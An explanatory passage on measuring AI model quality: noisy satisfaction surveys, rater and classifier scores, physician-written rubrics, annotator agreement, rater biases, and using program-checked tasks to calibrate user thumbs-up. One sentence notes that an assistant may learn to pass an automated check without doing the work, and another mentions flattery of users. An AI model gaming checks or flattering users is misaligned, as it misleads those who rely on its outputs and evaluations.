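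Broader questions about satisfaction or well-being are closer to what a company should care about, but the answers rarely reveal the effect of one change. Facebook found that its measures of how users felt about the company were often too noisy to guide everyday decisions. To detect a change of 0.01 standard deviations, a company would need about 157,000 answers from each group.

Quality scores from raters or classifiers don't depend on who clicks, and participants believed that many of them improve long-term retention. Such scores led to the reversals at Facebook and YouTube, where activity was lower at first and higher later. For an assistant, a classifier could flag unsupported claims or agreement with a user's mistake.

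Experts can judge things that users can't, such as whether medical advice is safe. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians from over 30 countries to write scoring guides for long, complex conversations. But ordinary raters often disagree, which can hide progress. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Training a reward model hardly changed its agreement with one randomly chosen annotator, but raised its accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed. A company can therefore train on cheap single judgements but should test on pairs that several people have judged.

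Raters may also have the opposite of a novelty bias, because they tire of a friendly phrase long before most users do. They can also reward charm, as users do, when they rank replies by how engaging they are. Meta gave its annotators this task, among others.

Flattery and fading novelty don't affect the result when a program checks a calculation or runs a piece of code. This removes both biases from the part of the reply that the program checks, although an assistant may learn to pass the check without doing the work. The program can't judge whether a condolence letter is kind, or whether an explanation suits a nervous beginner.

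A company can still use tasks that a program can check to decide how much to trust user reactions on other tasks. It could compare the thumbs-up rates of right and wrong answers on the checkable tasks, separately for new and long-standing users. If users approve of wrong answers as often as right ones, the company should give their reactions no weight when judging accuracy on similar questions. If only new users do so, it can keep the reactions of long-standing users.
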